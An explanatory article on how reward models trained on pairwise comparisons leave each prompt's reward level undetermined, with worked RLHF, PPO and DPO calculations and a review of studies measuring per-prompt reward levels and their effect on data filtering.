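# Why reward models learned from comparisons have no fixed zero point, and what this does to language-model fine-tuning

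## How does a language model learn from comparisons between responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores.

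Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. Someone who could not write a good summary of a court ruling can often tell which of two summaries is better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the modern form of learning from comparisons to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained agents to play Atari games using human choices between stretches of play. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and later work used the sequence of steps from OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as a template.

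### From supervised model to reinforcement learning

A pretrained language model continues text, so it may respond to a question about the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers therefore first fine-tune it on prompts paired with good answers, about 10,000 in the InstructGPT recipe as Lambert describes it. The resulting supervised model answers in the expected format.

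Next, the supervised model generates several responses to one prompt, and an annotator chooses between them or ranks them. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. Both responses in a pair always answer the same prompt, so annotators never compare a poem written for one user with a tax explanation written for another. A language model with written instructions on what to favour can supply the labels instead of a person, and the later steps stay the same.

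The reward model usually starts as a copy of the supervised model. Developers add a small linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. They then train the whole model on the comparisons. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this step and 31,000 for the next.

In that last step, the supervised model becomes the policy, reinforcement learning's term for whatever selects the actions. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Training also keeps a frozen copy of the supervised model, called the reference policy, to measure how much the policy has changed.

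### Where learned reward models remain in use

Much of the reinforcement learning that developers now apply to language models uses a program, rather than a learned reward model, to check responses. The program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs generated code against tests. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), developers use this approach mostly in mathematics and coding, where deterministic checks exist. They use learned reward models for preferences that are hard to express as rules, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

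Published training recipes combine the two in different ways. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an open model from NVIDIA, describes a main stage of reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, followed by a separate RLHF stage for instruction following, robustness and the quality of interaction. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a specialist "alignment teacher" for chat, trained primarily with RLHF. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a single stage of general training that combines fixed rules with two kinds of reward model.

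*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides evidence on whether the reward model is dispensable. It varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. Gains in mathematics and code hardly depended on either. Training on chat prompts with a reward model did nearly as well as training on mathematics with a checker. Gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and with a checker they levelled off whatever the prompts. The pattern held across reward models and model families. However, the runs were small, at 20 to 27 GPU-hours each, and covered only single-turn answers without extended reasoning, so they are weaker evidence about training at the scale of a commercial model.

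Several recent recipes use a generative reward model, a language model that judges responses by generating text about them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) has this judge compare every pair of responses that the policy samples for a prompt. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) has it compare each response with a fixed reference response, then converts its confidence into a probability of winning. *Step 3.5 Flash* still trains the judge on preference pairs, with a loss much like the one for older reward models that output only a number, which is based on a statistical model of choice several decades older than language models.

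### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength p, and competitor 1 beats competitor 2 with probability p1/(p1 + p2). Reward modelling writes each strength as e^r, which allows r to be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r1) then leaves an expression in the difference between the two scores:

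P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. In the model, people's choices depend only on one number per response and on chance. Lambert calls this assumption a useful approximation that often works well in practice.

Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. For a pair in which the annotator chose y+ over y−, the loss is

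loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)).

For example, a reward model might score two responses to the same prompt, giving A a 1 and B a 0. If the annotator chose A, the chosen response's score minus the other's is 1, the model's probability for that choice is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the difference is −1, the probability is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. If the scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69 whichever response the annotator chose.

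In a well-fitted reward model, the size of the gap also reflects how reliably one response beats another. When A wins every comparison, a wider gap always lowers the loss (a gap of 3 brings it down to 0.05), so training keeps pushing the scores apart. When annotators disagree and A wins 73 per cent of the time, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1. However, the loss does not determine where on the scale the two scores lie.

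### What the fine-tuning maximises

With the reward model in hand, developers could simply look for the policy with the highest expected reward. That tends to go wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for responses resembling those it has learned from, and a policy under strong pressure drifts away from them. The usual objective therefore charges for distance from the reference policy. For each prompt x it is

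expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts its probability on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the price: a large β holds the policy close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

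Suppose the policy in the example starts with the same probabilities as its reference, 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Its expected reward is 0.5 and the penalty is zero, so its objective is 0.5. A policy that always answered A would have an expected reward of 1 and a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69. At β = 1 its objective would be 0.31, which is lower than before training.

The best policy lies in between. Its exact probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 1 this gives A a probability of 0.73 and the objective a value of 0.62. At β = 0.1 it gives A more than 0.9999. For real prompts, rescaling would require a sum over every possible response, which takes far too much computation, so developers use reinforcement learning to approach the best policy. They commonly subtract the penalty from the reward and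 score each response by r(x, y) − β(log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)).

### The policy gradient

Leave the penalty aside for a moment. The expected reward for a prompt is the sum, over all responses, of π(y | x) × r(x, y). Only π depends on the parameters of the language model, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore itself an average over the policy's own responses:

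gradient = average over y drawn from π of r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x).

Training can estimate an average from a sample, without enumerating every response. It samples a response, finds the direction in parameter space that makes that response more probable, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward. If the reward is negative, the parameters move in the opposite direction. This is the core of REINFORCE, the simplest of the policy-gradient algorithms that Lambert describes.

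In the example, suppose one parameter θ controls the policy, with π(A) = sigmoid(θ) and θ = 0 at the start. Raising θ increases log π(A) at a rate of 0.5 and decreases log π(B) at the same rate. The update is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 if the policy samples A and 0 × (−0.5) = 0 if it samples B. The average, 0.25, is the true slope of the expected reward, but each individual update misses it by 0.25. With billions of parameters and few samples per prompt, this variation between samples becomes a serious practical problem.

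### Baseline, advantage and critic

The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled response, from the reward before the update. This doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the model's responses is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by the baseline.

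The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. A baseline of 0.5, the expected reward in the example, gives A an advantage of 0.5 and B an advantage of −0.5. Sampling A now yields an update of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and sampling B yields (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so either sample alone gives the right answer. Sampling B now lowers its probability because it is worse than average.

The expected reward for a real prompt is unknown, so it has to be estimated. One solution is a critic, another network V that learns to predict it. The critic is typically a separate copy of the language model with a numerical output, and it trains alongside the policy by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the actual rewards. It makes a prediction at every token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step, so the advantage can differ from one part of a response to another.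 In the example, an ideal critic would predict 0.5 before the first token. If the critic predicts poorly, part of the prompt's general reward level remains in the advantage.

A critic takes a lot of memory, so some algorithms replace it with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. *Step 3.5 Flash* still trains a critic together with the policy, even though it samples eight responses per prompt for its human-preference tasks.

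### Proximal policy optimisation

Generating responses is slow, so developers like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the samples. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Lambert associates with early RLHF, corrects for this with the ratio ρ, the probability of the sampled text under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO then limits how far a batch can move the policy by maximising

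min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage),

where the clip function holds ρ within the stated bounds. At the first step ρ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary policy gradient. With ε at 0.2, a sample of A in the example stops contributing once the probability of A has risen from 0.5 past 0.6, and a sample of B stops once its probability has fallen below 0.4. If the policy moves the wrong way, the clipping does not apply and the sample continues to pull it back. In language models the calculation runs token by token. The full arrangement keeps four networks in play: policy, reference policy, reward model and critic.

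### Comparisons in training, single scores in use

The reward model is trained on the difference between two responses' scores, but reinforcement learning uses the score of each sampled response on its own. Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1 and response B a score of 0. Scores of 11 and 10 would fit the annotators' choices equally well, because the difference is still 1. But if the policy sampled A during reinforcement learning, PPO would receive 11 instead of 1, and the critic would have to learn to subtract the extra 10.

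## Why do comparisons leave the reward level of each prompt undetermined?

The amount added to both scores, 10 in the last example, can also vary from prompt to prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a poetry request and subtracting 3 from the score of every response to a tax question would leave the reward model's training loss unchanged.

### The cancellation

Call the added amount the prompt shift, c(x). It can be any number for each prompt, but it must be the same for all responses to that prompt. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), then

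r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = r(x, y1) + c(x) − r(x, y2) − c(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

Both reward functions therefore predict the same probability for every choice and have the same loss on every dataset, however large. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They state in Lemma 1 that equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences.

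If annotators compare every pair of responses to a prompt often enough to reveal the exact probability P of each choice, the prompt shift is the only freedom left. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives

r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = log(P/(1 − P)),

so a probability of 0.73 always means a gap of 1. Two reward functions that predict the same probabilities must have the same gaps. Now pick any response y0 and let c(x) be r′(x, y0) − r(x, y0). The gap between y0 and every other response is the same under both functions, so r′ exceeds r by c(x) for all of them.

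Gradient descent doesn't determine the level either. If the annotator chose A over B and the model scores them 1 and 0, the derivative of the loss is −0.27 for A's score and +0.27 for B's. A training step therefore raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, and their average stays at 0.5. With scores of 11 and 10, the derivatives are identical and the average stays at 10.5. If a reward model stored a separate number for each response, plain gradient descent would never change a prompt's average score. A neural network shares its parameters between responses, so training does change the averages, but the loss doesn't depend on them.

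### Rankings of several responses

An annotator who ranks nine responses provides more information than one who compares two. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best response with probability proportional to e^r, then picks the next best from the remainder in the same way, and continues until none are left. The probability of ranking y1 first, y2 second and so on down to yK is the product, for k from 1 to K, of the factors

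e^(r(x, yk)) / (e^(r(x, yk)) + … + e^(r(x, yK))).

With two responses, the first factor is the Bradley-Terry probability and the last is 1.

Adding c(x) to every score multiplies every exponential by e^(c(x)). This factor appears in the top of each fraction and in every term of the bottom, so it cancels. For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C give the ranking A, B, C a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49, and scores of 11, 10 and 9 give the same probability. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a well-known problem with the Plackett-Luce family. Statisticians usually have to impose an extra constraint on the scores before they can guarantee anything about the estimates.

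### Responses as a graph

A graph shows how many constants a dataset leaves free. Each response is a node, and a link joins two responses if annotators have compared them. Each link fixes the difference in score between its two responses, and these differences add up along a path. If A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 2 more than C, then A scores 3 more than C, even if nobody compared A with C. The score of any one response in a connected group therefore fixes all the others, which leaves one free constant per connected group.

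Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so no comparison connects the rewards for different prompts. A dataset with InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts therefore leaves at least 33,000 additive constants undetermined, one or more for each prompt.

Comparisons may leave more than one constant per prompt undetermined. Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, all four being responses to one prompt, and A and C each win 73 per cent of the time. Scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 fit these choices, but so do scores of 1, 0, 6 and 5. The second set raises only C and D, so the two sets differ by more than a constant for the whole prompt. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the best policy gives C and D a combined probability of 0.5 under the first set and 0.99 under the second. If annotators also compared B with C often enough to show how often each wins, only a constant added to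 all four scores would remain undetermined, and it would not affect the best policy.

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) study which responses developers should pay annotators to compare. When each response has a separate score, their analysis requires the comparisons to connect all of a prompt's responses to one another, directly or indirectly. They credit this condition to Shah and colleagues' 2016 analysis of pairwise comparisons.

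The eigenvalues of a matrix give the number of constants that the comparisons leave free. Let v be a list of changes to the scores, one per response, and add up (v_i − v_j)² over all the compared pairs. The sum is zero only if v has a single value within each connected group, so that no gap between compared responses changes. The matrix that defines this sum is the graph Laplacian, and it has one zero eigenvalue for each connected group. For three responses with links A–B and B–C, its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3, so one constant is free. Without the link B–C, they are 0, 0 and 2, so two are free. The responses to a prompt are all connected exactly when the second-smallest eigenvalue is above zero.

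### The same ambiguity in a model's parameters

A neural network computes its scores from shared parameters, so the free constants correspond to directions in parameter space. Han and colleagues study a language model trained directly on comparisons, with its log-probabilities serving as rewards, but their argument also applies to a separate reward model. For each compared pair, they take the gradient of the reward gap with respect to the parameters. A small parameter change perpendicular to all these gradients leaves every gap unchanged to a first approximation, so comparisons, however many, cannot determine how far the parameters should move in that direction.

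In a simple example from one of their simulations, a vector x describes each prompt and a vector a of the same length describes each response. The score is a weighted sum of the entries of x, the entries of a and the products of matching entries. Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt cancels the terms that contain only entries of x. The weights on those terms, a third of the total, therefore have no effect on any comparison, and they produce a prompt shift.

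Some reward models have no weights that can raise or lower all of a prompt's scores by the same amount. If a model scored each response by its length alone, multiplied by one learned weight, the comparisons would determine that weight and therefore every response's score. But the levels would follow from the designer's assumption that only length matters. The annotators' choices couldn't confirm the levels, because adding a different constant for each prompt would fit those choices equally well.

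In their proofs, Han and colleagues restrict the parameters to the directions that comparisons can identify. If each response has its own score, this makes the scores for each prompt add up to zero, so scores of 1 and 0 become 0.5 and −0.5. Under this restriction, they prove that the trained policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes, among other things, that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that the language model can represent the best policy. The result holds even though comparisons can't identify the other directions, because the best policy doesn't depend on them.

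### Why the best policy stays the same

In symbols, the best policy under the KL penalty is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over all responses.

Rafailov and colleagues derive this by rewriting the objective. Expected reward minus the penalty is the average, over responses drawn from π, of r − β log(π/π_ref). Since r equals β log e^(r/β), and π_ref e^(r/β) equals Z(x) π*, the objective becomes

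β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy being trained. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy, and its objective value is β log Z(x). In the example with rewards 1 and 0, equal reference probabilities and β = 1, that value is the 0.62 found earlier.

A prompt shift multiplies both the numerator of π* and every term of Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels. Equivalent rewards therefore have the same best policy, which is Rafailov and colleagues' Lemma 2. For example, adding 10 to both rewards, which makes them 11 and 10, raises the best policy's objective from 0.62 to 10.62 but leaves its probability of A at 0.73.

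A more general argument doesn't need the formula for π*. The response probabilities of any policy add up to 1, so a prompt shift raises every policy's expected reward for that prompt by c(x). The KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so it stays the same. The objective therefore rises equally for all policies, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. This holds even if the language model is too small or too constrained to represent π*. It also holds when the objective is averaged over many prompts, as long as the policy doesn't influence which prompts it receives.

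The argument concerns exact values of the objective, but training algorithms work from samples. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to the reward leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but affects PPO. PPO can therefore produce different results from two reward models that contain identical information about preferences.

### Choosing one reward from each class

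Each set of equivalent rewards forms a class, and every member has the same best policy. It is sometimes useful to pick out a single member. Taking logarithms in the formula for the best policy and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it is a prompt shift. Rafailov and colleagues define a normalising operator that does this to any reward:

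normalised reward = r(x, y) − β log Σ π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)),

where the sum runs over all responses. Their Theorem 1 states that every class contains a reward of this form, provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. This result allows direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training method they introduce, to fit a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model.

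They also prove that each class contains only one such reward. Suppose there were two, β log(π/π_ref) and β log(π′/π_ref), which differed by a prompt shift c(x). Then π′ would equal π multiplied by e^(c(x)/β) for every response. Both sets of probabilities must sum to 1, so e^(c(x)/β) must be 1 and c(x) must be 0.

For rewards of 1 and 0 with equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the steps are

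- Z = 0.5 × e^1 + 0.5 × e^0 = 1.86;
- β log Z = 0.62;
- normalised rewards: 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 for A and 0 − 0.62 = −0.62 for B.

The logarithms of the probability ratios agree, since log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. For rewards of 11 and 10, the operator subtracts 10.62 and gives the same two numbers.

A normalised reward of zero means that the best policy gives a response the same probability as the reference policy does. This zero point depends on β and the reference policy, neither of which comes from the annotators. If β were 0.1 instead of 1, the normalised rewards would be 0.07 and −0.93. If β stayed at 1 but the reference policy gave A a probability of 0.2, they would be 0.70 and −0.30, and the gap between them would still be 1.

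Normalising also doesn't recover how good the responses to a prompt are overall, because the operator gives each class a unique representative by removing the level. Suppose that both responses to one prompt are excellent and both responses to another are useless, but in each pair the better response wins 73 per cent of the time. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, each prompt's two responses get normalised rewards of 0.38 and −0.62.

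### Comparisons in tasks with several steps

Reinforcement learning often involves tasks with many steps, such as a language model producing a response token by token. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) study how much can be learned about the reward in such tasks from different kinds of data. In their setting, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and each transition has a reward. A complete run is called a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with each further step discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Annotators choose between trajectories as in the Bradley-Terry model, with returns as the scores, and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

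Their Theorem 3.8 covers comparisons between any two fragments of trajectories, of any length and from any starting state. These comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, with no free constant. The zero point comes from the empty fragment, which has a return of 0 because it contains no transitions. If annotators preferred a single transition to the empty fragment 73 per cent of the time, that transition would have a reward of 1, given the same noise level as in the earlier examples.

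Theorem 3.9 covers complete trajectories that begin in one of the task's initial states. These don't include the empty fragment, which would serve as a fixed point, so a transformation called potential shaping can change the rewards without changing the comparisons. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, with 0 for states that end the task, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the return, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the return changes only by −Φ(s0), where s0 is the initial state.

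For example, take a task with two steps, rewards of 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Let Φ be −10 at the start, 2 in the middle and 0 at the end. The first reward becomes 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 10 = 11.8 and the second becomes 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. The new return is 11.8 − 0.9 = 10.9, which is 10 more than before. The middle value of Φ moves reward from one step to the other but doesn't change the return.

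Under Theorem 3.9, potential shaping leaves comparisons unchanged only if Φ has the same value, k, at every initial state. Annotators here can compare trajectories that start in different states, and unequal values of Φ at those states would change the comparisons. In the graph, all the trajectories form one connected group with one free constant.

For a language model, the prompt is the initial state and the response is the trajectory. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so Φ can take a different value for each prompt without changing any comparison. Skalse and colleagues don't state a separate theorem for this case, but their argument applies to each initial state separately and leaves one free constant per prompt, c(x) = −Φ(x).

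Skalse and colleagues also consider such an ambiguity harmless for a particular use if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result. By this test, a prompt shift is harmless for finding the best policy, but not for deciding whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another.

### Scale, order and missing comparisons

Other ambiguities in learned rewards can change the best policy, and the first is scale. Doubling every reward turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88. Bradley-Terry comparisons can therefore rule out the doubling, but only because the model assumes a particular amount of noise in people's choices. If annotators were twice as consistent, so that the probability was sigmoid(2 × gap), a gap of 0.5 would produce 0.73. The usual loss avoids this ambiguity by setting the consistency factor to 1, so it measures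 rewards relative to the annotators' inconsistency.

If the better response always won, a reward gap of 1 would produce the same choices as a gap of 100, so the comparisons would give no information about scale. Noisy comparisons can therefore be more informative than perfect ones, as Skalse and colleagues point out, because the size of a gap can be inferred from how often the worse response wins. Real datasets often contain only one judgement of each pair. If a response has won every comparison, the size of the gap the model learns depends on when training stops and on what else constrains the network.

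The scale of the rewards affects the policy because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In the example with β = 1, doubling the rewards would raise the best policy's probability of A from 0.73 to 0.88. Developers can compensate for a uniform error in scale by adjusting β.

A more serious ambiguity arises if the Bradley-Terry model has the wrong form. Skalse and colleagues note that with many other kinds of noise in people's choices, comparisons wouldn't reveal the size of the gaps between scores. In the extreme case, comparisons provide only the order of the responses, and any scores in that order fit equally well, whether 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 10. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the best policy gives the top response a probability of 0.67 under the first set and more than 0.999 under the second.

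In tasks with several steps, order alone can sometimes reveal more. Suppose one action has a reward of 1 and another has a reward of 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice has the same return as taking the second once, so an annotator who is indifferent between them reveals the ratio of the two rewards, leaving only their scale unknown. This doesn't work for a reward model that gives one score to a whole response, because it has no step rewards to add up.

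Comparisons also leave undetermined the reward of any response that nobody has compared. In Skalse and colleagues' theorems, the reward of a transition that can never occur in the comparisons can take any value. Similarly, an uncompared response is an isolated node in the graph, so its reward can shift by its own constant. Almost every possible response to a prompt is uncompared. Collecting more comparisons of the same few responses doesn't help, and Han and colleagues add that comparing near-duplicates leaves some directions in parameter space unidentified no matter how many labels developers collect.

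An error in the score of an uncompared response can change the best policy, because it changes that response's score relative to the others for the same prompt. A trained network still gives every such response a score, just as it gives every prompt a reward level. The comparisons do not directly determine either number, so both depend on the network's starting weights and on how it generalises from the pairs it was trained on.

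## What level does a trained reward model give each prompt, and is it only noise?

The linear layer at the end of a reward model multiplies each entry of the network's final internal state, h(x, y), by a weight and adds up the results. Some models also add a constant b, called the output bias:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b.

Raising b raises both scores in a pair by the same amount, so the derivative of the loss with respect to b is the sum of its derivatives with respect to the two scores. Those two derivatives are always equal and opposite (−0.27 and +0.27 in the earlier example), so the gradient for b is always zero. Training therefore leaves b at its starting value, unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each step.

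The differences between prompts' levels come from the term w · h(x, y). The bias is a single constant that shifts all prompts equally, so leaving it out doesn't fix the levels.

### How features carry over between prompts

For one comparison, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

−(1 − P) × (h(x, y+) − h(x, y−)),

where P is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If an entry of h has the same value for both responses, its weight gets no gradient. Suppose one entry is 1 when the prompt concerns tax and 0 otherwise, and its weight happens to start at 0.3. Comparisons leave the weight at 0.3, and every response to a tax question scores 0.3 higher than it otherwise would. This part of the level is an accident of initialisation.

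Suppose another entry is 1 when the response is a refusal. On some prompts, annotators preferred a real answer to a refusal, so training moved this entry's weight to −2. The same weight applies to a prompt whose sampled responses are all refusals, so all of that prompt's scores are 2 lower, even though no comparison linked it to another prompt. This low level is informative because the responses really are unhelpful.

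Real networks are more complicated because training also changes the earlier layers that compute h. But the network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from comparing responses to some prompts affects the levels of others. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, suggest two reasons why the levels might end up on a common scale, though they call both speculation. Preference datasets usually contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so a single scale may be easiest for a pretrained network to learn. Refusals and similar responses may also lose comparisons whatever the prompt.

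### Predicting a prompt's average reward

Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested whether a prompt's average reward can be predicted before a language model has answered it. They took 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, and sampled 32 responses to each from five language models. Three reward models, all trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, scored the responses. For each combination of language model and reward model, the researchers fitted a linear model to predict the average score from an embedding of the prompt, a list of 1,024 numbers that a separate network computes from its text.

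On prompts not used for fitting, the predictor explained 46 to 59 per cent of the variance in average reward for one reward model, 29 to 45 per cent for another and 22 to 44 per cent for the third. Part of this came from differences between the four prompt categories. On mathematics prompts alone, several predictors did no better than guessing the average.

If each prompt's level were an independent random number, no predictor could do this on new prompts. But a predictable level need not reflect quality, since the accidental 0.3 for tax questions would also be easy to predict.

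The study's main application doesn't show whether the levels are meaningful either, because it would work equally well if they weren't. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used the predictions for routing, which means sending each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted reward after subtracting a penalty for computation. This produced more reward for the same computation than always using one model or choosing at random. But routing compares models on the same prompt, so a shift shared by all responses to that prompt cancels out. It cancels out even in the predictions, because they were fitted with ridge regression, which is linear in the rewards, on the same prompts for every model.

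### How much of the variation lies between prompts

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compares reward models' levels with human ratings from HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two public datasets in which annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. Unlike choices between responses, these ratings can show that the responses to one prompt are better overall than those to another.

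Their measure is the between-prompt variance share. Write each score as an overall average, plus an amount a for the prompt, plus an amount e for the individual response. The share is

variance of a / (variance of a + variance of e).

The share is close to 1 if the responses to each prompt have similar scores but prompts differ widely, and 0 if prompts don't differ. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 because the calculation subtracts the differences between prompts that would arise by chance. Adding a suitable prompt shift can give a reward model any share from 0 to just under 1 without changing its Bradley-Terry loss.

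On the 519 validation prompts of HelpSteer2, with two responses each, the share was −0.01 for the human ratings and between 0.34 and 0.64 for six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three of these were trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings, and the two groups' shares overlapped. On 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, the share was 0.26 for the human ratings and between 0.45 and 0.65 for eighteen scorers, mostly reward models but also a few language models acting as judges.

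The gap on HelpSteer may be smaller than it looks. Only one annotator rated each response, and random errors in ratings add to the variation within prompts. After correcting for this under four assumptions about the annotators' reliability, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the human share between 0.32 and 0.55. On HelpSteer2 the correction makes no difference, since the share is already about zero. But annotators rated the two responses to each prompt in sequence and may have graded one relative to the other, which would hide differences between prompts. The datasets also differ in their annotators and in where the responses came from, so we can't tell from this study why their human shares are so far apart.

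Some of the variation in levels does not appear in human ratings. On single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, all the released models scored responses to the longer half of the prompts 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations lower than responses to the shorter half, though human ratings hardly differed between the halves. Chance in training also affects the shares, which ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across five small reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same comparisons with different random seeds.

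Other variation does track the ratings. Across HelpSteer prompts, a model's average score had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human rating. Part of this could reflect the particular responses, since the model and the human raters scored the same ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore also compared the model's average on half of each prompt's responses with the human average on the other half. The correlation fell to 0.22 to 0.31, compared with 0.38 between the human averages of the two halves. The models' levels therefore contained a good part of the information about a prompt that human ratings of other responses would have given. On a set of Reddit posts, with votes as the ratings, the same test gave a correlation of only 0.00 to 0.09 between the models' averages and the votes, compared with 0.54 between the votes on the two halves.

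### Replacing the prompt with a generic instruction

To test whether the levels depend on the prompt's text, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", and scored the same responses again. The shares stayed high, at 0.44 to 0.59 for the six reward models on HelpSteer2. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so a network can give them similar scores even without the prompt. For example, responses to a question about tax all discuss tax, often in a similar format.

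But the levels changed a great deal. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score before and after the replacement ranged from 0.01 to 0.54 across the six models. The correlation with average human ratings fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. A high share can thus come from the responses' common subject and style, but agreement with human ratings depended on having the actual prompt. The scores after the replacement may be unreliable in other ways, though, because reward models rarely see a long, specific answer to "Please respond." in training.

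### Selecting responses across prompts

Developers use reward models to filter training data as well as to train policies. Filtering by score compares responses to different prompts, so the level the model gives each prompt affects which responses are kept.

For example, suppose the two responses to one prompt have human ratings of 4 and 3 and reward scores of 3 and 2, while the two responses to a second prompt have ratings of 2 and 1 and scores of 1 and 0. If we keep the top half by score, we keep both responses to the first prompt, and their average rating is 3.5. Centering subtracts an estimate of each prompt's average reward from its responses' scores. If the estimates are 2.5 and 0.5, the centered scores are 0.5 and −0.5 for each prompt. The top half is now the better response to each prompt, with an average rating of 3.

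Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran this test on the 378 HelpSteer prompts, keeping the best 30 per cent of the 1,512 responses. To estimate a prompt's average reward, they generated twelve new reference responses with two small language models and averaged their scores. Centering subtracts the same number from the scores of all of a prompt's candidates, so it doesn't change their ranking.

With raw scores, the selected responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model. Random selection would give 2.83 and perfect selection 3.73. Centering lowered the average for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the model with the largest drop, centering replaced half of the selected responses. The new responses had an average rating of 2.65 and the ones they replaced 3.31, which accounts for the whole drop (0.5 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33).

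Sampling error in the reference averages explains little of this, since a version that corrected for it still lost 0.04 to 0.31 points. Subtracting only part of the reference average didn't help either. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used half of the prompts to choose the best fraction to subtract, it was zero in nearly every case. Centering also reduced the quality of selections for all six models on IFEval, a set of prompts whose instructions a program can check. On a set of news summaries, it clearly reduced quality for four of the six.

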